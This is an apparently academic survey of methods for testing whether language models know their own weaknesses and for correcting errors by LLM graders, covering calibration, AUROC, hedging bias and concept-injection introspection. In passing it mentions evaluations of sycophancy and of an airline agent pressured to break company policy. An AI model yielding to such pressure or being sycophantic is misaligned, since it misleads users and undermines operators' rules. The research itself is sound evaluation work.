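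The results in mathematics partly answer the objection, because they show that selecting disagreements doesn't automatically give the tested model a lead. The researchers selected the disagreements in the same way, and no self-advantage appeared. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tested models trailed the best outsider by 0.004 to 0.011. Outsiders also did better on GSM1K, but its subsets contained only 142 to 216 questions.

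But the reversal hurts an outsider only if its activations contain information about its own success, beyond how hard the question is. Ashuach and colleagues think that success in maths depends on the problem's structure rather than what a particular model remembers. If so, the outsiders had no such signal to reverse in maths, so the objection also predicts no lead there.

The factual results therefore suggest that at least one model in a pair has information about its own success, but they don't establish which one. If only Gemma has this information, Gemma will lead when it is tested. Llama will also lead when it is tested, because Gemma's signal will then predict Llama's success in the wrong direction.

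It would help to check whether the model's own AUROC is clearly above 0.50, since that score doesn't depend on the outsider. Averaged over a network's layers, only some of the factual scores were clearly above 0.50. At the best layer, they were about 0.53 to 0.59, though picking the best layer inflates them a little. It would also help to use an outsider whose answers did not determine which questions were in the subset, such as a third language model or an embedding model, which doesn't answer questions.

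The lead on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, where models are thought to retrieve facts. This also fits the idea that models have some information of their own. Moran and Whiting's near-zero result on SQuAD doesn't contradict that idea, because a model's activations may contain information that its yes-or-no answer doesn't convey.

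### Removing the other models' average accuracy

An evaluator can also keep all the questions but split them by the reference model's result. In the example, the groups are the 700 questions the reference model got right and the 300 it got wrong. Its result is the same for every question within a group, so it can't make predictions there better or worse. If the tested model's confidence still separates its right answers from its wrong ones in both groups, that confidence contains information that the reference model's result does not.

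The average accuracy of many models is a better measure of difficulty than one model's right or wrong answer. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, used such an average to test 27 open and 6 proprietary models that take images as well as text. For each kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, a model saw a definition and two example questions, then predicted how many of 100 new questions it would answer correctly.

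The models were poor at predicting their own accuracy. On average, the open models predicted 84% and reached 72%. Across pairs of task types, weighted by the gap in accuracy, their predictions were lower for the type they did worse on 52% of the time. The other models' average accuracy was lower on that type 94% of the time. When Kim and Moon asked directly which of the two types a model would do better on, the open models chose correctly 42% of the time.

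A model that matched the 94% would know a lot about visual tasks, but not necessarily anything about itself. Kim and Moon therefore used a *partial correlation*, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing what a third explains. For each model, they fitted two straight lines across 11 kinds of task:

accuracy = a + b × (other models' average accuracy) + e

prediction = a′ + b′ × (other models' average accuracy) + d

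Here e is how much better or worse the model does on a kind of task than its line suggests, and d is how much more or less it expects of itself. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between d and e. It is zero for a model whose predictions follow only shared difficulty, and also for one that correctly states its overall level but nothing more. Three of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash illustrate the calculation:

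| Kind of task | Accuracy | e (points) | Predicted accuracy | d (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Visual maths | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |
| Finding small details | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |

The model correctly predicted that it would do better at reading text and worse at visual maths, but its prediction about finding small details was wrong. Across all 11 kinds of task, its partial correlation was 0.33. A correlation this large could easily arise by chance with only 11 points, so only averages over many models are very informative.

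A simpler method would subtract the other models' average from both the prediction and the accuracy, then correlate the two differences. Kim and Moon found that this gives a positive score even to a model that predicts the same accuracy for everything, because the same average appears in both differences.

The partial correlation averaged +0.12 over 26 open models, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a check, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, which gave −0.01. The interval for the difference between the two results just included zero. With different example questions in the prompt, the average partial correlation fell to between +0.02 and +0.05. These results give little evidence that the models could state their own particular weaknesses.

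The models did have particular weaknesses, so a lack of them wasn't the reason. The difficulty of each kind of task across all models explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, and each model's overall level explained 36%. The remaining 20% came from strengths and weaknesses particular to individual models. These had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 points that Kim and Moon would expect from the limited number of questions alone.

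More of this information appeared once the models started answering. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind and, without grading the answers, averaged the probability the model gave to them. The partial correlation between this average and accuracy was +0.26 (interval +0.18 to +0.34), and it was positive for 23 of the 26 models. The correlation was −0.01 when they used other models' probabilities on the same questions, and only +0.13 when they used the confidence each model stated right after answering.

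| Model | Stated prediction | Answer probability, five questions per kind | Answer probability, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 open models | +0.12 | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.45 | +0.16 | +0.49 |

The answer probabilities contain information about the particular model, but the model may not be able to use or report it. Anyone who can see the probabilities can calculate the same average. The model also has to attempt some questions first, so the average doesn't show that it knew its weaknesses in advance.

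Training did not give the models that knowledge either. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task absent from the training data. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall. But on pairs of tasks where a model's order of difficulty was the reverse of the other models' average, they chose correctly only 39% to 63% of the time. Across kinds of task, training raised the partial correlation for only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, and training on another model's record raised it about as much (to +0.40) as training on its own (to +0.36). For the other two models, the correlation fell with either record.

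### Asking about AI agents in general

Both methods so far need other models' results. A simpler control is to ask the model about AI systems in general instead of about "you". If its answers about "you" are really about AI systems in general, this should work just as well. Kim and Moon tried this by asking about "a typical vision-language model". In 59% of cases, the answers identified the task that was harder for the model itself, compared with 52% when they asked about the model.

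Blandfort and Pawar made this *generic-subject control* central to their study of sycophancy and other behaviours. When the models saw the exact test questions, their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well (a correlation of +0.28) as their answers about "you" (+0.24). The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of +0.35 with the model's behaviour.

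The comparison between +0.24 and +0.35 is not quite fair, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models by checking each model's predictions about itself against every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. The difference of 0.02 is too small to be strong evidence of self-knowledge.

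All these correlations are low partly because of measurement noise. If an evaluator uses 20 questions to estimate how often a model gives in to pressure, the estimate will be somewhat off, and even a perfect predictor won't match it exactly. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating repeated measurements, excluding cases where noise outweighed the real differences. The models' predictions about themselves typically reached about 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of their failure.

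A model can also fail because it has little to know about itself that isn't true of other models. To estimate how much there is, Blandfort and Pawar combined the noise ceiling with the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average behaviour:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, other models account for 44% of the measurable variation, and the remaining 56% is model-specific. The model-specific share was about 4% for accuracy across exam subjects, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. If a model can't predict its accuracy across subjects better than outsiders can, that is little evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. For an airline customer-service agent under pressure to break company policy, the model-specific share was about 97%.

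Some caution about the high figure is warranted because the final test of the airline agent compared only seven conditions. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares to rank the evaluations and treat them as upper limits on what a model could know. The models also saw only the start of each airline conversation, so they might predict poorly because a long exchange is hard to foresee.

A model asked a generic question about what AI agents would do could base its answer on what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar removed every "you" from the instructions around the test questions, and the scores were still almost the same (+0.37 for the model itself and +0.38 for AI agents in general). But a model could still react to the test questions as it reads them. In a preliminary analysis of exam accuracy, when models predicted the scores of another named model, their predictions fitted their own scores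 better (+0.28) than those of the named model (+0.21). The generic question may therefore carry some information about the model answering it.

A more direct test avoids much of this problem. Blandfort and Pawar took the difference between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI agents in general. They compared this with the difference between the model's behaviour and the other models' average. If asking about "you" prompted any self-knowledge, the two differences should rise and fall together, but they were essentially unrelated (−0.03, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.04).

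Their partial correlation is slightly more compatible with self-knowledge. After the other models' average behaviour was removed, predictions made with the exact test questions still correlated at +0.12 with a model's own behaviour (interval +0.05 to +0.20). Blandfort and Pawar point out that some of this could come from general insight into the questions that the average missed. So a positive partial correlation is necessary for a claim of self-knowledge but doesn't prove it. The same caution applies to Kim and Moon's results.

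### Choosing a control

| Question | Control | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know which individual questions it gets right or wrong when another model does the opposite? | Disagreement subset | Marked answers from both models to several thousand questions | The outsider's information about its own success points the wrong way |
| Does the model know which kinds of task or situation bring out its particular strengths, weaknesses or habits? | Partial correlation | Results from many other models | It credits anything that the other models' average misses |
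| Does a model's statement about how it would behave contain anything specific to that model? | The same question about AI agents in general | A second set of answers and a record of the model's behaviour | The model may still draw on its own reactions |

A claim of self-knowledge is stronger if it passes more than one of these controls. For instance, a model might do better when asked about "you" than about "AI agents in general" just because the first wording is clearer, and a partial correlation might show whether the gain is specific to that model.

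Someone who only wants to know which answers to check, or which tasks to give to a better system, doesn't need to separate self-knowledge from shared difficulty, because shared difficulty is useful information for that purpose. Kim and Moon had models hand over the kinds of task they expected to do worst on, and scored the order from 0 for random to 1 for the best possible. The order based on the open models' own predictions scored 0.02, while the order based on other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. Answer probabilities gave a score of at most 0.22, even though they contain more information about the particular model.

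Testing on disagreement subsets also takes many more questions than a normal test. The 1,000 questions in the example yield only 200 disagreements, and the tested model is right on 50 of them. An AUROC near 0.50 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08, which is more than twice the largest average lead in the factual tests with the larger outsider. With 10,000 questions, the margin would fall to about ±0.025, roughly the size of the leads.

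## Using a stronger model to mark the answers

Lucky guesses lower AUROC on multiple-choice tests. They are rare on free-text questions, but free-text answers are harder to mark. A program that checks for the reference wording marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared such a program with human markers on 141 short answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

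Language models can do much better. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked using reference answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.97 and 0.93 between Gemini and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. Most graders are worse than this, and their mistakes affect every score that compares confidence with correctness.

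### Strict and lenient graders

Graders tend to err in one direction, which depends partly on whether they have a reference answer. Without one, they mostly err by marking wrong answers correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), such false passes made up over 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made when grading without a reference answer.

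Graders are often too strict when they have an answer key. Feng and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade answers against a list of reference answers for each question. It marked about 20% of the correct answers wrong and about 3% of the wrong ones correct. The errors often came from the lists, which left out acceptable answers or had gone out of date. About 30% of the answers labelled wrong in the dataset itself were factually correct.

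When the researchers also gave the grader facts retrieved from Wikipedia and a fixed form to fill in, it rejected only 8% of the correct answers, but it accepted 7% of the wrong ones. The retrieval used only the question, so the answer couldn't influence which facts the grader saw. The simpler grader was more accurate on answers that already matched the references.

A strict grader can make a model look much worse than it is. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language-model grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The grader failed another 10.8% that the raters had marked correct, and passed only 0.9% that they had marked wrong. It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while the human raters put it at 72.0%.

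### Correcting the accuracy

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity (how many correct answers it passes) and specificity (how many wrong ones it fails) can correct the accuracy it reports. For the legal grader, these were 0.85 and 0.97. Suppose the grader for the small model's 1,000 answers has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85:

| | Marked correct | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
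| Truly correct | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Truly wrong | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row and would report an accuracy of 63%. If we call this the judged rate, the earlier formula for the share marked correct becomes

judged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

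In the example, the formula gives (0.63 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60, which is the correct figure. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

The direction of the error depends on the tested model's accuracy as well as on the grader. This grader overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any model above that. At 75%, its false passes and false failures cancel out.

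The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is close to zero. At the limits reported for most graders in the Singapore study (0.96 and 0.25), the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the judged rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected rate. The formula can also return a negative accuracy, in which case *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero.

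### How many answers to mark by hand

Nobody knows a grader's exact sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Their confidence interval for the true accuracy allows for chance in the calibration set as well as in the test. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected accuracy is

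variance = [ j(1 − j)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here j is the judged rate, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The grader marks n answers, and the calibration set contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones.

For the small model, an evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would report 63%, with an interval from 60% to 66%. The method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval from about 51% to 68% with 100 answers in the calibration set, 40 of them wrong, and from about 53% to 66% with 200 answers. The corrected intervals are wider because they include the uncertainty about the grader.

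Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 answers, 200 hand-marked ones and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw marks almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the grader's errors cancelled out.

They also used GPT-4.1 mini to judge which of two chatbot replies users had preferred. The correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An evaluator may need far more human labels to distinguish two similar models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to both models can make the worse one appear better.

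An evaluator who already has 200 human marks may not need a grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the average of the same number of human marks. Even then, the grader helps only when the tested model's accuracy isn't close to 0% or 100%.

Their correction still works if the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test. But it assumes that the grader's chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is really correct. That assumption is particularly risky in a test of metacognition, because that chance may also depend on how confident the tested model was.

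### Two graders with the same error rates

Suppose two graders each mark the small model's 1,000 answers with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. Each grader passes 60 wrong answers and fails 30 correct ones, and each fails 5% of the confident correct answers and 5% of the unsure correct answers. The graders differ only in which wrong answers they pass.

One grader makes errors regardless of confidence. It passes 15% of the 120 confident wrong answers and 15% of the 280 unsure ones, which is 18 and 42. After failing 24 confident correct answers and six unsure ones, it produces this table:

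| Errors unrelated to confidence | Confident | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 474 | 156 | 630 |
| Marked wrong | 126 | 244 | 370 |

With only two levels of confidence, AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers that are confident and the share of wrong answers that are unsure. The true value is (480/600 + 280/400) / 2 = 0.75. The evaluator would calculate (474/630 + 244/370) / 2 = 0.71 from this grader's marks.

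The other grader passes only wrong answers that the tested model gave confidently. All 60 of its false passes come from those 120 answers:

| False passes on confident answers | Confident | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 516 | 114 | 630 |
| Marked wrong | 84 | 286 | 370 |

The AUROC is now (516/630 + 286/370) / 2 = 0.80. This overstates how well the small model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, because the grader has marked 60 of its confident mistakes as correct.

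Measured accuracy is 63% with either grader, and the correction brings it to 60% in both cases. Checking the graders' overall error rates could not show which one inflated the AUROC. If all 60 false passes had been unsure answers, the AUROC would have been 0.67. If which answers make up the 30 false failures also varies, the AUROC can range from 0.65 to 0.85 while sensitivity, specificity and corrected accuracy stay the same.

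Other scores have the same problem. A user who accepts only confident answers gets 80% accuracy, but the evaluator would report 79% with the grader whose errors are unrelated to confidence and 86% with the grader that passes confident mistakes.

A score can also be wrong in the same way under both graders, as with the expected calibration error (ECE). If "confident" stands for 90% and "unsure" for 50%, the true ECE is 0.14, but both graders give 0.11 because the extra 30 passes make the model look slightly less overconfident.

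An evaluator might try to repair the AUROC by applying the accuracy correction separately to the confident and unsure answers, using the overall sensitivity and specificity. This works when errors are unrelated to confidence. For the grader that passes confident mistakes, it makes things worse:

| | Confident correct | Unsure correct | Total correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 480 | 120 | 600 | 0.75 |
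| Grader's marks | 516 | 114 | 630 | 0.80 |
| After correction with overall rates | 532.5 | 67.5 | 600 | 0.86 |

The total is now right, but the AUROC is further from its true value than before. The grader passes half of the confident wrong answers and none of the unsure ones, but the formula assumes that it passes 15% of each.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because its errors are correlated with those of the imperfect test used as the reference standard. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method tested performed poorly in simulations with correlated errors.

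### Errors that favour one measure of confidence

The two graders illustrate a general result that Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They studied how marking errors affect comparisons between methods of measuring a model's uncertainty, such as the probability it assigns to its answer or how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

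When errors are unrelated to the measure of uncertainty, AUROC moves towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their equation then simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the example, a is 570/630 and b is 340/370, so a + b − 1 is 0.82. The true AUROC is 0.25 above guessing, so the measured one is 0.82 × 0.25 = 0.21 above guessing, which is 0.71 again.

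This kind of error has a limited effect when an evaluator compares several measures of confidence on the same answers. Every measure's score moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough answers the best measure still scores highest, provided that a + b is greater than 1. However, the differences between the scores shrink, which makes them harder to detect.

When the same property of an answer affects both the measure and the grader, the grader's errors no longer cancel out of the comparison. A measure's AUROC goes up if the grader tends to pass mistakes that the measure scores as confident, and goes down if the grader tends to pass mistakes that the measure scores as uncertain. The evaluator could then pick the wrong measure, and collecting more answers would only make the wrong result look more certain.

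Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect with seven ways of marking answers, which they call correctness functions. Some count the words an answer shares with the reference answer, others compare numerical representations of the two texts, and two use language models as judges. They used these functions to compare eight methods of measuring uncertainty across four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the uncertainty methods.

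Length explained much of this. One common measure of uncertainty uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Each factor is below 1, so longer answers look less certain. Word-overlap scores also penalise longer answers, because a full sentence shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference. A long correct answer therefore tends to get a low probability and a failing mark, so the measure appears to have detected a mistake.

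Answer length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty under the word-overlap scores, although a word count doesn't show what a model knows. It came last when language models judged the answers.

The researchers also collected four human marks for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The human markers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86. A larger Qwen model, prompted to act as a judge, agreed with them at 0.80 to 0.85, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check one text against another, at 0.82 to 0.87. The best word-overlap score agreed with them at 0.71 to 0.75. Another word-overlap score had a kappa of zero at a threshold used in several earlier studies, probably because full-sentence answers share too few words with one- or two-word references to reach it.

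Language-model judges were therefore the best of the methods tested, and the ranking of uncertainty measures was more stable when they marked the answers. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against human marks before using it on a new task. A judge's errors could have causes other than answer length, such as the answer's wording or using the same model to judge answers and measure uncertainty.

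Researchers can also make their own method look better by choosing a favourable correctness function. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately picked the most favourable function for each method. Perplexity, which is based on the average probability of the words in an answer, was among the top three methods 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several language-model judges, and 44.4% of the time with the most favourable function.

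Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the score separately with several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the scores. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging does not correct mistakes that all the judges make, such as marking a correct answer wrong when it is missing from the reference list.

### A wrong mark can reverse a choice between confidence scores

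Feng and colleagues show how a single mark affects the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better. On one correct answer in their study, the model's raw confidence was 1.00, which should score 0, and its recalibrated confidence was 0.72, which should score 0.08.

Exact matching marked the answer wrong. Raw confidence then scores 1.00 and the recalibrated version 0.52, so the comparison favours the version that doubted a correct answer. In general, when a marking error affects one answer, it changes the difference between two confidence scores by

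−2 × (confidence A − confidence B) × (mark given − true mark)

The error shifts the comparison by −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56, in favour of the recalibrated version. If the two versions had stated the same confidence, the error would not have affected the choice between them. A few errors on answers where their confidence differs widely can therefore matter more than many errors elsewhere.

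Across the 141 answers, the versions chosen with exact matching looked 0.239 points better than raw confidence but were 0.103 points worse under human marks. A system that accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 to reject eight more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the loss under human marks was only 0.017 and could have been due to chance, so the large reversal may not be typical.

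### Graders that react to hedging

A grader's errors can correlate with the confidence an answer expresses because the grader reads the words that express it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked and added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" without changing what the answers claimed. Five language models then marked the different versions using a reference answer.

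GPT-4o marked 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct when they contained no hedging phrase, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. With Llama 3 8B as the marker, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Human markers were about 87% accurate regardless of the phrasing.

The table below applies three of the graders' measured rates to the small model, treating its confident answers as confidently phrased and its unsure answers as hedged.

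| Grader | Correct answers passed (confident / hedged) | Wrong answers failed (confident / hedged) | AUROC for the small model (true value 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% / 47.8% | 61.6% / 87.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% / 73.7% | 83.3% / 88.6% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.4% / 88.5% | 0.68 |

Llama 3 8B is clearly the worst of these graders, yet it gives the small model the highest AUROC. It marks more than half of the hedged correct answers as wrong, which makes the small model's hedges look better justified than they are. GPT-4o comes closest to the true AUROC, but only because two distortions nearly cancel. It would have given 0.68 if its overall error rates had been the same but hedging had not affected its marks.

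These graders date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to phrasing. It is still safer to remove the hedges before marking, or to ask for the model's confidence in a separate reply that isn't given to the grader.

But that doesn't make the grading errors independent of the tested model's confidence. The model may have low confidence on an obscure question whose answer key is also incomplete, so correct answers marked wrong could still be concentrated among its low-confidence answers. And a grader that has learned the same falsehood as the tested model will pass the mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

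### Checking confident and unsure answers separately

Researchers should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for confident and unsure answers. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest grouping answers by other properties that might influence a grader, such as response length, then estimating the error rates within each group, correcting each group's results, and combining them.

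For the grader that passes confident mistakes, the calculation looks like this:

| | Judged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (600) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.50 | (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45 = 0.80 | 480 |
| Unsure (400) | 0.285 | 0.95 | 1.00 | (0.285 + 1.00 − 1) / 0.95 = 0.30 | 120 |

This recovers the original table and the true AUROC of 0.75. With more confidence levels, the evaluator needs error rates for each level or for a few broad bands.

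Finding enough answers to estimate these rates is difficult. A random sample of 100 of the small model's answers would contain only about 12 that are both confident and wrong. If the grader marked half of them as wrong, the estimated specificity for confident answers would be 0.50, with a margin of error of about ±0.28.

Sampling by the grader's marks makes better use of the human markers' time. The evaluator divides the answers into four groups (confident or unsure, marked correct or marked wrong) and has people mark a random sample from each. Multiplying the share of truly correct answers in a sample by the size of the group it came from gives an estimate of how many answers in that group are correct. The evaluator then doesn't need to calculate sensitivity or specificity. The samples must come from the test itself, because the share of answers marked correct that are truly correct depends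 on the tested model's accuracy.

In the example, an evaluator who split 200 human marks evenly between the four groups could estimate the AUROC for these 1,000 answers with a margin of about ±0.047. That is only slightly better than the ±0.055 from marking 200 answers at random and ignoring the grader. Using 120 of the 200 marks on confident answers that the grader passed, where most of the uncertainty lies, would reduce the margin to about ±0.033. An evaluator can find which group needs more marks by first checking a few answers from each.

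Answers chosen because they look difficult can help show what kinds of mistake a grader makes, but they are not useful for estimating how often it makes them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer for unsupported claims in models' responses about invented films, cities and scientists. When a neutral prompt asked the models to reconsider, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were right in a sample weighted towards hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

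Crayton also found that a good overall result can hide large differences between groups. The scorer agreed with a language-model rater on 92.4% of 288 responses, but the share of harmless responses that the scorer wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With only 48 responses per kind of prompt, even differences this large could have been due to chance.

In a larger check on matched cases, the scorer measured a 9.3-point increase in the rate of unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with the neutral prompt. The language-model rater measured an increase of 2.3 points, which could have been zero. An evaluator comparing confident with unsure answers faces the same risk, because a difference in the grader's errors between the two groups looks like a difference in accuracy.

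Separate error rates don't help if the estimates are too imprecise. For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected the scorer's result with rates estimated from the 48 responses per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When the rater labeled the matched cases directly, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton estimates that when false-positive rates are around 20% to 30%, detecting a 10-point difference between them takes about 292 truly negative cases in each group.

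The small model gave only 120 confident wrong answers, so an evaluator could detect a grader that passes half of them but could easily miss a difference of 10 points. If an error of that size would change the conclusion, the evaluator needs either a longer test or people to mark all the confident answers that the grader passed.

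## Using a stronger model to read and rate self-assessments

If the small model describes its confidence in its own words instead of choosing a label, a rater has to classify each reply as confident or unsure. Suppose the rater misreads 10% of the unsure replies as confident, regardless of whether the answers are right. This moves 12 correct answers and 28 wrong ones into the confident group, and the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.725. A rater that has seen which answers were marked correct may make errors that favour the small model. If it reads 12 unsure correct replies as confident and 12 confident wrong replies as unsure, the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

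### Turning hedged wording into a number

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging only by the response. The rater, Gemini Ultra, read a question and an answer, extracted the claim and scored its decisiveness from 0 to 1.

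They compared this score with the tested model's internal confidence, which they estimated by asking the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the first. For an answer with one claim, the comparison is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

*Faithful calibration* is the agreement between a model's wording and its internal confidence. If the small model writes "probably Lisbon", the rater scores the wording 0.7 for decisiveness, and 14 of the 20 new answers agree, its faithfulness is 1. If it had written "Lisbon" without a hedge, its decisiveness would be 1 and its faithfulness 0.7. Faithfulness doesn't measure correctness, so a model that answers "Lisbon" all 20 times without a hedge is perfectly faithful even if the treaty was signed in Rome.

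Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that each level of confidence counted equally, which means a model that never hedges would score about 0.5. Without special instructions, the five models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result, 0.70, came from telling Gemini Ultra to hedge when it was uncertain. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with 16 models, which averaged 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set of questions.

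To check the rater, Yona and colleagues added hedges such as "highly likely" to 100 answers and found that its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret those phrases. But when Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on 300 answers, the original method's scores correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings. Their own method, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash and a new prompt, reached 0.67. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they used the same texts to choose the best of seven models and several prompts. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.88 on short texts with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

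The weak correlation casts doubt on small differences between the scores in the original study. The study's main finding is more reliable, because even a poor rater can tell when an answer contains no hedge.

A high correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee accurate faithfulness scores. If a rater scored every phrase 0.2 too low, its ratings would correlate perfectly with human ratings, but a model whose wording exactly matched its confidence would get a faithfulness score of 0.8 instead of 1. The error wouldn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

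Evaluators need to handle refusals separately. A rating prompt reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) assigns refusals a decisiveness score of 1, so including them in the average would make a cautious model look assertive.

Even a perfect rater would supply only half of the comparison. Gani and colleagues measured internal confidence in several ways for models that reason at length before answering. On olympiad maths problems, the reasoning of a small DeepSeek-R1 model had an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its internal confidence was 0.91 when they calculated it from word probabilities and 0.73 when they resampled its reasoning steps. The same text was therefore slightly too hesitant by one measure and too assertive by the other. (The 0.91 also depends on how the researchers chose to scale the probabilities.)

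### Grading reports of injected concepts

A rater can also decide whether a model has noticed something about its internal state. In Lindsey's concept-injection experiment, the 20% success rate of Claude Opus 4.1 depends on the verdicts of another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet read each response and checked whether it met four criteria:

- It says that the model notices an injected thought.
- It identifies the right concept.
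- It reports the injection before mentioning the concept.
- It is coherent.

A response had to meet all four criteria to count as a success. The third criterion excludes cases where the model could have worked out the answer from what it had already said. With "amphitheaters" injected, Opus began to describe its state as normal, blurted out the word, remarked that this was odd and only then reported an injected thought. With "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm.

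A less specific question could have given a very different result. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus said yes in 42% of 50 trials, compared with 20% without an injection. Only two of the 50 responses suggested that Opus was aware of the concept, but a rater that counted every "yes" would have reported 21 successes.

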